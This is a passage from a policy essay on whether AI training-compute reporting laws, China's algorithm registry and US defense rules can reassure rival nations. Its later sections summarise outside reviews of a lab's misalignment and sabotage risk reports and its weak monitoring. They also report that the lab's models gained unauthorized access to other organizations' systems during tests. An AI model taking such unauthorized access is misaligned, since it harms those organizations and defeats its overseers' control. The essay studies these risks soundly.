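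Pachocki conceded that the graph shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and promise not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. In return, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

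Each company thus gave the other information about training that California doesn't require them to disclose. The exchange took 12 days, and each side could see what it received in return. That makes it a better example of reassurance between firms than anything filed under SB 53, although neither company promised to slow down.

A loss curve would be weak evidence of a six-week delay. An updated graph might show a gap between models, but gaps also occur in normal development. Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could keep improving its models while the curve stayed the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could game the measure. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Each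 company also calculates its own figures, which Pachocki himself says are difficult to compare across companies.

A Chinese developer can read the same graphs and announcements but has less reason to believe them. It shares no regulator with Anthropic, and METR is an American organization. An analysis published by Fudan University emphasized that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause depended on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. Anthropic itself had argued that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By that standard, a Chinese company has little reason to change its plans because of one American company's unverified delay.

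The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese reader could believe that the delay was real and still conclude that Anthropic meant to stay ahead.

Amodei has proposed a more helpful rule, which would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. If the company also had to post a dated notice that training had begun, OpenAI and Chinese developers could look for one in November and December. Finding none would be evidence of a delay, provided that skipping the notice carried a serious penalty. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would barely deter a company from hiding a profitable run, so competitors would have to rely on an employee to speak up.

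## How a foreign reader interprets the duty: China's algorithm registry

The case for reassurance also depends on foreigners taking a reporting duty as a sign of restraint. China's algorithm registry is a good test of whether they will, because part of it is public and foreign analysts have been interpreting it since 2022.

An American official might search the registry for evidence that Chinese companies are holding back from large training runs. The first difficulty is that the registry has no compute threshold.

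### Who has to file

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. These rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), cover algorithms that generate, personalize, rank or search content, and those that assign work, such as deliveries to drivers. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning that it could sway opinion or get many people to act together.

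The provider has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, where the service uses it, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept them, issue a number and publish the entry. A provider that files false documents can lose its registration and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

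Rules on synthetic media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", followed in January 2023. They require filings both from companies that offer such services and from companies that supply the technology, as the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 explain in their overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Baidu therefore filed its Ernie model twice, once for its own app and website and once for products it sells to businesses.

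China's interim measures on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that could sway or mobilize the public. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company could therefore carry out the world's largest training run without filing anything under these measures, as long as it kept the model for its own use.

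The regulator deliberately exempted model development. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) reports that the regulator added the explicit exemption after public comments on its April draft, and that this greatly reduced the burden on companies during development. The exemption counts against reading the registry as a sign of restraint, because the regulator gave up authority over the stage at which restraint would happen.

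### What the regulator learns

The public entries are very short. The *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), a list of algorithms registered by that August, gives each one's name, type, company, product, main use and filing number. The entry for NetEase's news app, for example, describes an algorithm that uses people's past clicks to choose which stories to send them as notifications.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first 30 registrations, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. It found almost no meaningful detail, even in the longer descriptions on the registry's website. The social network Weibo gave a description of its "hot search" ranking that an outsider could have guessed: the sum of three kinds of popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

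Sheehan and Du then read the manual that companies use to fill in the forms. Its screenshots showed that companies also had to name every training dataset and its source, declare any biometric or personal information, and upload the self-assessment. None of this appeared in the public entries. Sheehan and Du also concluded that, contrary to what some people had supposed, the government did not get direct access to the algorithms or their code.

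The regulator has since added a much more demanding procedure for chatbots and other public generative AI. Bit Wise described it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk after interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers said that the original filing is largely a formality, but that the newer one involves repeated tests before launch. If officials dislike how a model behaves, the company adjusts it and tries again.

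The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains how to file a large model. A company submits a security assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, so officials can see what the model would answer if the filters failed. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the national regulator does the same.

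Chinese officials can therefore learn a good deal about a model's behavior before the public uses it, though by then the company has finished the training run.

### Do the forms ask about chips?

Neither the 2022 rules nor the interim measures require a developer to state its training hardware or computation. The materials listed in the Guangzhou guide don't mention them either. But companies get the filing form from the provincial regulator, and the form could ask for more than the guide lists, so it's unclear whether developers must describe their chips.

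CSET notes that technical requirements for generative AI published in 2024 added a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software, which hints that developers might have to report their training compute. The assessment might well name the chips, but its purpose is presumably to find out whether a developer depends on unreliable suppliers, and it could do that without recording how long the chips ran.

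The other hint comes from Peking University's *校内大模型項目登记表* (2026), a form on which staff and students register their own AI projects. It has fields for the number and maker of the training chips, the owner of any outside cloud service, the province or foreign country where the servers are, and the number of tokens of text used in training. The university may have copied these fields from the regulator's form, since it also asks whether the regulator has registered the underlying model. Or it may just want to know what its researchers are doing.

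Even these answers would not reveal the size of a training run. They would include the number of chips but not the hours they ran. At the speed in the earlier H100 example, 20,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in a week and 9 × 10^25 in three and a half months. The answers would also include the number of tokens but not parameters. DeepSeek's V3 and the one-trillion-parameter model in the first worked example both used about 15 trillion tokens, but the latter would have taken about 27 times as much computation.

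An official with the completed form could still rule out some projects as frontier training runs, such as one with 50 chips. If developers must list their chips and the chips' location on the regulator's own form, the Chinese government has a partial record of their hardware. Inspectors could add to that record under Article 19 of the interim measures, which requires providers to explain the size and source of their training data on request and to give technical help. The same article requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

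### Counting registered services

The number of registered services is public and has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives it a year later. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20.

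| Date | Generative AI services that completed the national filing | Applications registered locally because they use a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China added 446 services to its registry in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The lists count products, and many companies can build products on one model, so an American reader could easily mistake these additions for a surge in large training runs. The 133 services added in September and October include three that run on phones, which are too small for frontier models. As of June 2025, Epoch AI had counted only 33 models worldwide above the EU threshold, so nearly all the Chinese services must be based on smaller models or share a few large ones.

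The lists help a foreign reader identify who is active. China Daily reported that they include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. However, the government publishes only successful filings. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 percent were registered. Universities and other research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. An outsider cannot tell whether officials held back an unregistered model or its developer never applied.

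### Censorship, industry or control

The best-supported reading of the registry is that it is a means of controlling content. The interim measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content to be central to the government's tests. The requirement to submit blocked keywords also shows companies that officials care about content. Sheehan adds that the synthetic media rules protect the "nation's image" as well as people's rights over their own likeness.

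China's rules have purposes besides content control. According to CSET, the 2024 requirements name more than 30 safety risks. Some concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history, while others, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to a European regulator. The 2022 rules also protect delivery workers and ban unfair price discrimination between customers.

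Those protections fit a second reading, that the registry helps the government manage an industry. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, a translation of the 2022 rules, that the final version gave more agencies a role, including the industry ministry. The interim measures encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips and share computing power.

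Chinese officials often present the registry as evidence of industrial success. In December 2025, Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) reported the number of filings alongside breakthroughs in computer chips, AI and software. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) promoted the city's 30 percent share of the country's registered models. China would probably not advertise the figures this way if it wanted to tell foreigners it was slowing down.

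Beijing has also made filing faster. According to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), the city offers companies individual guidance. Officials who wanted to slow developers down could have let the queue grow, although even a long wait would only delay the launch of a finished model, and the company could train its next one in the meantime.

Some foreign analysts read the registry much as the Beijing officials do. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes it as a comprehensive list of the generative AI tools released in the country, and treats it as data on how competitive Chinese AI is. *China's AI Policies*, a survey of rules up to May 2026, discusses disclosure requirements together with the rules for releasing AI products. It treats computing power separately, as something the Chinese state and markets are working to expand.

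The third reading is that the registry gives the government power to stop an AI company, though experts disagree about how much. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms only register their security assessments locally and need no license. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise mostly agrees with Sheehan about public generative AI, because officials test it before release and can keep it offline.

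Even Chinese lawyers find it hard to say whether a filing amounts to permission, so a foreign official could easily get it wrong. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, writes that the legal nature of a filing is disputed and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for making information public.

A foreign official who sees China's algorithm registry only as censorship will learn nothing from it about the size of Chinese training runs. One who sees it as industrial promotion may conclude that China is racing. The registry is most likely to reassure an official who sees it as evidence that the government can stop its companies, since such a government could at least carry out a promise to limit training.

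### Whether China could enforce a limit and whether it wants one

The Chinese government has shown that it can remove AI products from the market. On July 31, 2023, a leading app store took down nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the necessary permits (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). In July 2026, officials reported that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

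The campaign also shows the limits of that control. It dealt with more than six times as many products as there were filed services and registered applications at the end of October. Officials can evidently stop many products, but many had also reached the public while breaking the rules. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the final national safety standard for generative AI, expresses doubt about how far the government can enforce the stricter provisions, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

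Officials can block an app through an app store, but a company doesn't need an app store to train a model. To stop a training run, officials would have to act through data centers, chip suppliers or the company's managers. They can learn from the registry whom to call, and perhaps where the chips are, but the registry does not require a company to tell them that a run is about to start.

Officials may also struggle to understand what companies tell them. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator in a meeting. They add that China's early attempts to control social media looked clumsy until officials understood the industry well enough to regulate it more tightly, but they leave open whether the same will happen with algorithms. The later tests of generative AI suggest that the regulator has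 at least become more demanding. A future Chinese government that wanted to limit training could add a question about planned runs to a system that developers already use.

That would still leave the question of whether it wanted to. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China's government could stop a large training run and a 30 percent chance that it would want to. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that ability and desire are independent:

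chance that China could and would stop the run = 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

If the registry convinced them that China was 90 percent likely to be able to stop the run, the result would rise to 27 percent. Certainty would raise it only to 30 percent. To raise it further, they would need evidence about what the Chinese government wants, and the registry provides little beyond evidence of a strong interest in content and in the industry's growth.

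Evidence that the Chinese government can control its AI companies can also make news of an enormous Chinese training run more alarming. Washington might attribute the run to one company's ambition if it thought the government had little control, but it would more likely conclude that the government had approved the run if it thought the government could have stopped it. An official who had read about the registry's tests and the app removals might therefore be quicker to mistake a commercial decision for a state program.

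Evidence that the Chinese government controls its AI companies would be most useful to a rival once there was an agreement to enforce. If American and Chinese officials agreed to limit training in their talks on AI, for example, Washington would want to know that Chinese companies would obey. The registry would give it some reason to believe that China could keep its side of the agreement. Without an agreement, the government could just as well use the same control to direct its companies to develop AI faster.

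### How Chinese readers may see American rules

Chinese readers face the same problem with American reporting duties. Chinese lawyers follow American rules, including state laws, and Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter lists Illinois's new AI safety law alongside Chinese regulations. But Chinese companies with customers abroad need this information for practical reasons, so their lawyers' interest doesn't show that they see an American safety law as a promise to slow down.

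Chinese readers may also be suspicious of these rules because of the context in which they read about them. *人工智能3.0* (2025), a book by the large Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, has a chapter on how the United States regulates AI. The next part of the book covers trade and geopolitics, including a chapter on an American investigation into the resale of H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which carried out that investigation, also proposed in 2024 to collect reports on training runs. A Chinese lawyer who knows the bureau mainly for keeping chips out of China might suspect that it wanted the reports for the same purpose, especially since Biden's order also covered foreign customers of American cloud providers.

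Chinese officials could also misread American law by assuming it works like their own. A public chatbot in China must pass government tests before launch. California receives risk reports under SB 53, but the law gives the state no general power to block a model. An official who assumed the two systems were alike would overestimate California's control and might think the authorities had approved every new American model. The Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo as an extension of American state power made a similar assumption, even without a reporting law as a basis for it.

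An American could make the opposite mistake, because the usual English word for the Chinese system, "registry," suggests a list that companies join by filling in a form. Someone who knew only the ten-day rule from 2022 would not expect officials to test a chatbot repeatedly and keep it offline until they were satisfied.

None of this is evidence that either government has changed its view of the other. Sheehan and Du explain how the registry works, as does Bit Wise, but neither source describes an American official who became less worried about Chinese training runs because of it. The Chinese law firms are advising companies on how to comply. Better evidence would be an intelligence assessment that cited a filing rule, or an official's statement that such a rule had influenced a decision to delay a training run. The analysts' work supports only the weaker conclusion that well-informed foreigners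 can interpret the same registry differently, as a tool for censorship, industrial planning or licensing.

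## What a truthful report leaves unproved

Even if a foreign government believes every filing made under a reporting duty, it can't conclude that developers are holding back. A filing describes a training run that somebody planned or started, and a company that decides against a run has nothing to file.

Suppose two countries each receive reports of three large training runs from their developers in a year. In the first country, the companies had enough chips for a fourth run but chose not to start it. In the second, the army carried out a fourth run in its own data center, where the reporting law doesn't apply. All six reports are accurate, but a rival that read them in full couldn't tell which country had stopped at three runs.

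A truthful report of three training runs doesn't prove that there was no fourth. A developer may have hidden one, used an exemption or kept it just below the reporting threshold. Only hiding a run breaks the law, so even good evidence that a country's developers obey the law doesn't rule out a run that was exempt or just below the threshold.

To learn more, the rival needs some chance of finding a run that nobody reported. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the rival was left with 180 restrained states and 280 racing ones after a reporting law passed. Suppose that every racing state has one unreported run, and that the rival's intelligence service would find it with probability d. If the service finds nothing:

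chance of restraint = 180 / (180 + 280 × (1 − d))

When d is zero, the estimate stays at 39%, however accurate the filings are. The service would need about a 36% chance of finding the run to raise the estimate to 50%, and about a 93% chance to raise it to 90%. Checking the three filings more carefully doesn't raise d unless this turns up signs of a run that isn't in them.

### Do thresholds still track capability?

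Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so runs below the threshold may still produce strong models, which makes a missing filing matter more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the factor at 4 or 5, depending on which family of models it compares. The error range for the estimate of 4 is 1 to 10, and a factor of 1 would mean no gain, so nobody knows the rate well.

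If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in a year and about 6 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed would fall from the American threshold to the European one in about 20 months. That would take just over two years at a factor of 3, and about seven months at a factor of 60.

The best models probably won't escape reporting this way, because a developer that wants to lead will usually combine better algorithms with more chips. But other developers can match last year's best models without reporting anything. That should worry a rival more if it fears a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, than if it mainly fears falling behind.

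A growing number of ordinary models will cross the reporting thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above that level and 165 above the EU threshold. An authority would then have far more reports, but most would concern models that no longer stood out.

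Training computation was already a poor guide to small differences between leading models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, with less computation than GPT-4.5, released in February. A rival that judged OpenAI's pace by the size of its training runs would have thought the company was slowing down just after it released a better model. OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary.

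Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its annual spending on computation for research was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. California's definition appears to leave out experiments with other models.

Training on more data doesn't always make a model markedly better. Elon Musk's xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. These comparisons involve a few leading companies with similar methods. A run 100 times larger than another will still usually produce a much better model, so a threshold can help officials decide which models to look at first.

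### Computation after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by running it for longer, so that it reasons through more steps or tries many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing compute thresholds, found that no regime attaches a duty to inference, the term for running a model.

*Beyond Training* argues that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. At the speed in the earlier H100 example, 1,000 chips could complete the smaller run in about 24 days. That run would be too small to report under the general American threshold and would be a tenth of the EU's threshold.

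Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates from OpenAI's published test results that 100 times more inference typically improves a model as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He therefore expects most further gains from this kind of scaling to come from longer reasoning. If he is right, reporting laws will cover a shrinking share of the computation that makes models capable.

Heavy inference still takes many chips, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it may be practical only on large clusters. Biden's order would have given officials some information about this, because it required companies to report very large clusters whatever they were used for. The EU and Californian laws have no equivalent requirement.

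A developer can use less computation by starting from someone else's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining. An army could download a free model and fine-tune it with that little computation. It probably wouldn't overtake the leading companies this way, but it might get the one military ability it wanted.

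### Models that nobody releases

Companies also use some of their best models only internally. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its most capable model in mid-July was used only inside the company. Outsiders learned about this model because Anthropic chose to tell them, and neither California's law nor the EU's would necessarily have required notice of the training run that produced it.

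Exemptions for defense leave a much larger gap. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to let outsiders count the chips in sensitive military data centers or see classified research programs. He adds that this is a problem even if no secret AI program exists, because rivals still need to verify that. A government holding back on AI would turn inspectors away to protect ordinary military secrets, and so would a government racing ahead.

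### Judging a company by its own documents

A filing can also be wrong. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't necessarily track exactly how much computation they use in training. If a developer used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and honestly undercounted by 10 percent, it would arrive at 9.9 × 10^25 and conclude that California's law didn't apply.

An authority that checks a filing usually starts from the company's own account. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much an outsider can learn this way. The reviews cover the dangers of models, not the size of training runs, but few outsiders have compared so many of an AI company's statements with its private evidence.

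In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

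*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), completed in October, was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on much more, including interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither.

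Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even though nobody had lied, a competitor with only the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

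METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but it gave readers little sense of how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure Anthropic was.

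In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Those developers are among the rivals that a report would have to reassure, so Anthropic had the most reason to withhold the details they would find most useful.

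An honest company may not know everything it should report. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. They found the missing transcripts in August, while preparing records for METR, an outside reviewer, and discovered a fourth incident in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

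SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The reviews were critical enough to suggest that METR doesn't simply approve what it reads, but the complaint about authority is harder to answer. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could drop out without a public announcement, so an outsider who saw no report on a company couldn't tell whether it had withdrawn or never taken part.

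The size of a training run is easier to check than a model's alignment, because size is a single number and the run leaves traces in electricity bills and chip records. But a reviewer who starts from a company's documents can find a mistake in them much more easily than a run the documents omit.

### When the government is the one cheating

A domestic reporting law is designed for a company that might hide something from a government that wants to find out. A foreign rival also has to consider that the government might be hiding a training run. The government could classify the project, tell the developer not to file and decline to prosecute. The regulator might not know about the run, and could then assure the rival in good faith that its files were complete.

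Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for this kind of cheating in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagine an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, where each side may spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading the checks. The cheating government also has physical access to its own chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore don't assume that a country's reports about itself are true, and they want checks that make it hard to lie without getting caught.

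One proposal is to aim for measures that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The earlier example of a run lasting three and a half months would then take more than 29 years. A domestic reporting duty wouldn't slow a secret government run, and a fine would do little to deter it because the government that ordered the run would also collect the fine.

Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide AI chips among other computers or build a secret data center. Searching for undeclared sites might work if a project needed more than 50,000 chips in one place. But a government could spread the work over several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, and better methods for training across distant data centers would make this easier.

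### Why a large lie is hard to keep

There is still good reason to think a big enough lie would be discovered. A large training run involves engineers, chip suppliers, an electricity company and often a cloud provider. If several of them keep records or make filings, anyone hiding the run has to make all the records agree. Penalties give each person or company involved a reason not to help hide it.

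Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim. Barnett adds that few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing.

Suppose 500 people know about a false filing, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently:

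chance that nobody exposes it = 0.995^500 ≈ 8%

The company would probably be caught within the year. A military program can screen its staff and imprison anyone who talks. If each person's chance of exposing the secret fell to 0.05% as a result, the program would have a 78% chance of staying secret for the year. As AI systems took over more of the research, the program would also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

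The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and broke it with a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. From 1987 it submitted yearly declarations about its biological research, as treaty members had agreed to do, but left out the weapons work. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. A leak after 14 years would come far too late for a rival deciding whether to delay a training run by six months.

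## When reporting alarms a rival

A rival that fully believes a true and complete report might still speed up its AI development, while the case for reassurance depends on it slowing down. It could see the reporting duty as preparation for a race, or learn from the report that the race is closer than it had thought.

### Reports for the defense industry

Because the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to justify its September 2024 reporting rule in terms of national defense. In the Federal Register (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, and that more advanced models could make their products more effective. It added that governments around the world were pursuing the same improvements, so American defense companies would need these models "to remain internationally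 competitive."

The bureau wanted to know how many companies were developing advanced models, planned to, or owned enough hardware to do so. The government could then decide whether it needed to "stimulate development". By the bureau's reasoning, American officials who learned that no large training run was planned might encourage one, whereas a rival might hope they would use the reports to delay a dangerous run.

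The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave safety reasons for collecting the information. It wanted to know whether models could cause accidents, withstand cyberattacks or help terrorists make biological weapons. But it linked these concerns to defense too, noting for instance that the government would struggle to use unreliable products where mistakes could kill. A bureau press release listed "furthering America's technological leadership" among its reasons.

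A generous reader would attribute much of this to the Act, which lets the government study whether industry can support national defense. Under that law, the bureau could hardly have argued that it wanted fewer large training runs. A Chinese analyst who knew American law well might therefore discount the military language, but a suspicious one might take it literally. The language gives some support to the view that a racing state is more likely than a restrained one to pass a reporting law.

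### Reports on foreign customers

On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent American developers a mandatory survey about their own models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department was starting to require American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer used their computers to train a large language model, according to Caixin's *U.S. Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024).

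The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came out three days later. Its stated purpose was to stop foreign hackers from misusing American cloud services, including to train models that could help automate attacks. When a foreign customer trained such a model, the cloud company would have had to report the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to supply the same kind of report.

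Biden used emergency powers instead of the Defense Production Act for this part of his order. In a letter to Congress, published with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said he was responding to a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The proposed rule would also have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban cloud accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a whole country, if she found enough malicious activity. That power came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021 and applied whether or not anyone was training AI.

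Under the proposal, a Chinese company training a large model on an American cloud would have been reported to a department that could cut off its access. Fortune (2024) described the proposal as escalating a technology conflict and warned that Washington could use the information to "choke off" Chinese firms' access to servers for training AI.

On the day the proposal came out, a Bloomberg reporter asked Wang Wenbin, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about that possibility. He replied that AI required a coordinated international response, "not decoupling, severing of chains or fence-building", and urged the United States to respect fair competition, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2024* (2024). He treated the proposal as a trade restriction and didn't mention hackers. But the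 reporter had described it as a way to choke off access, so Wang's answer is only modest evidence of how Chinese officials would have read the rule on their own. The question didn't cover the survey of American developers.

A Chinese commentary published the next week called the policy a "misfire" ban, because Chinese developers mostly use domestic clouds. CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen summarized it for ETO (2024), a CSET project that follows Chinese writing on technology. The proposal would have required reports without itself banning anyone from training a model, but the commentator evidently saw it as a step toward a ban. In CSET's response to the bureau, Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended delaying the provisions on AI models until American allies agreed to adopt similar rules. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) still lists the rule as a proposal,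 with no final version.

Chinese officials might have been somewhat reassured to see American developers report on themselves. But in the same few days, the same bureau proposed to collect reports on Chinese developers, and that was the proposal reporters asked Beijing about.

### The best models for soldiers and spies

Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 affects how a rival would interpret any report developers make, though it doesn't require them to report anything. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay" and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Agencies had 120 days to speed up their purchasing of new models and 90 days to plan for more computing power, including high-security facilities.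 A classified annex was to follow.

Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models by executive order three days earlier. An American official could describe the review as a safety check, but a foreign reader who had seen the memorandum could see it as the first step in supplying those models to the military.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) treats the two documents as parts of one system that runs from pre-release testing to government use, and it presents Washington's greater knowledge of advanced models as a way of building state power. It also predicts that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others will feel pressure to catch up. This is an academic analysis and may not reflect official thinking, but it shows that at least one informed Chinese reader didn't see the American government's interest in new models as a sign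 of restraint.

Trump also told intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI technology, including foreign AI policies that threaten American interests. If a Chinese regulator collected detailed reports on training runs, American spies would have orders to look for them. That gives China a reason to collect less information or guard the reports more closely, and either would make the reports less useful for reassuring rivals.

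### Why knowing a rival's position can be dangerous

Information about a rival could make a race more dangerous even if nobody mistook the reporting duty for a military measure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple mathematical model.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

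A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

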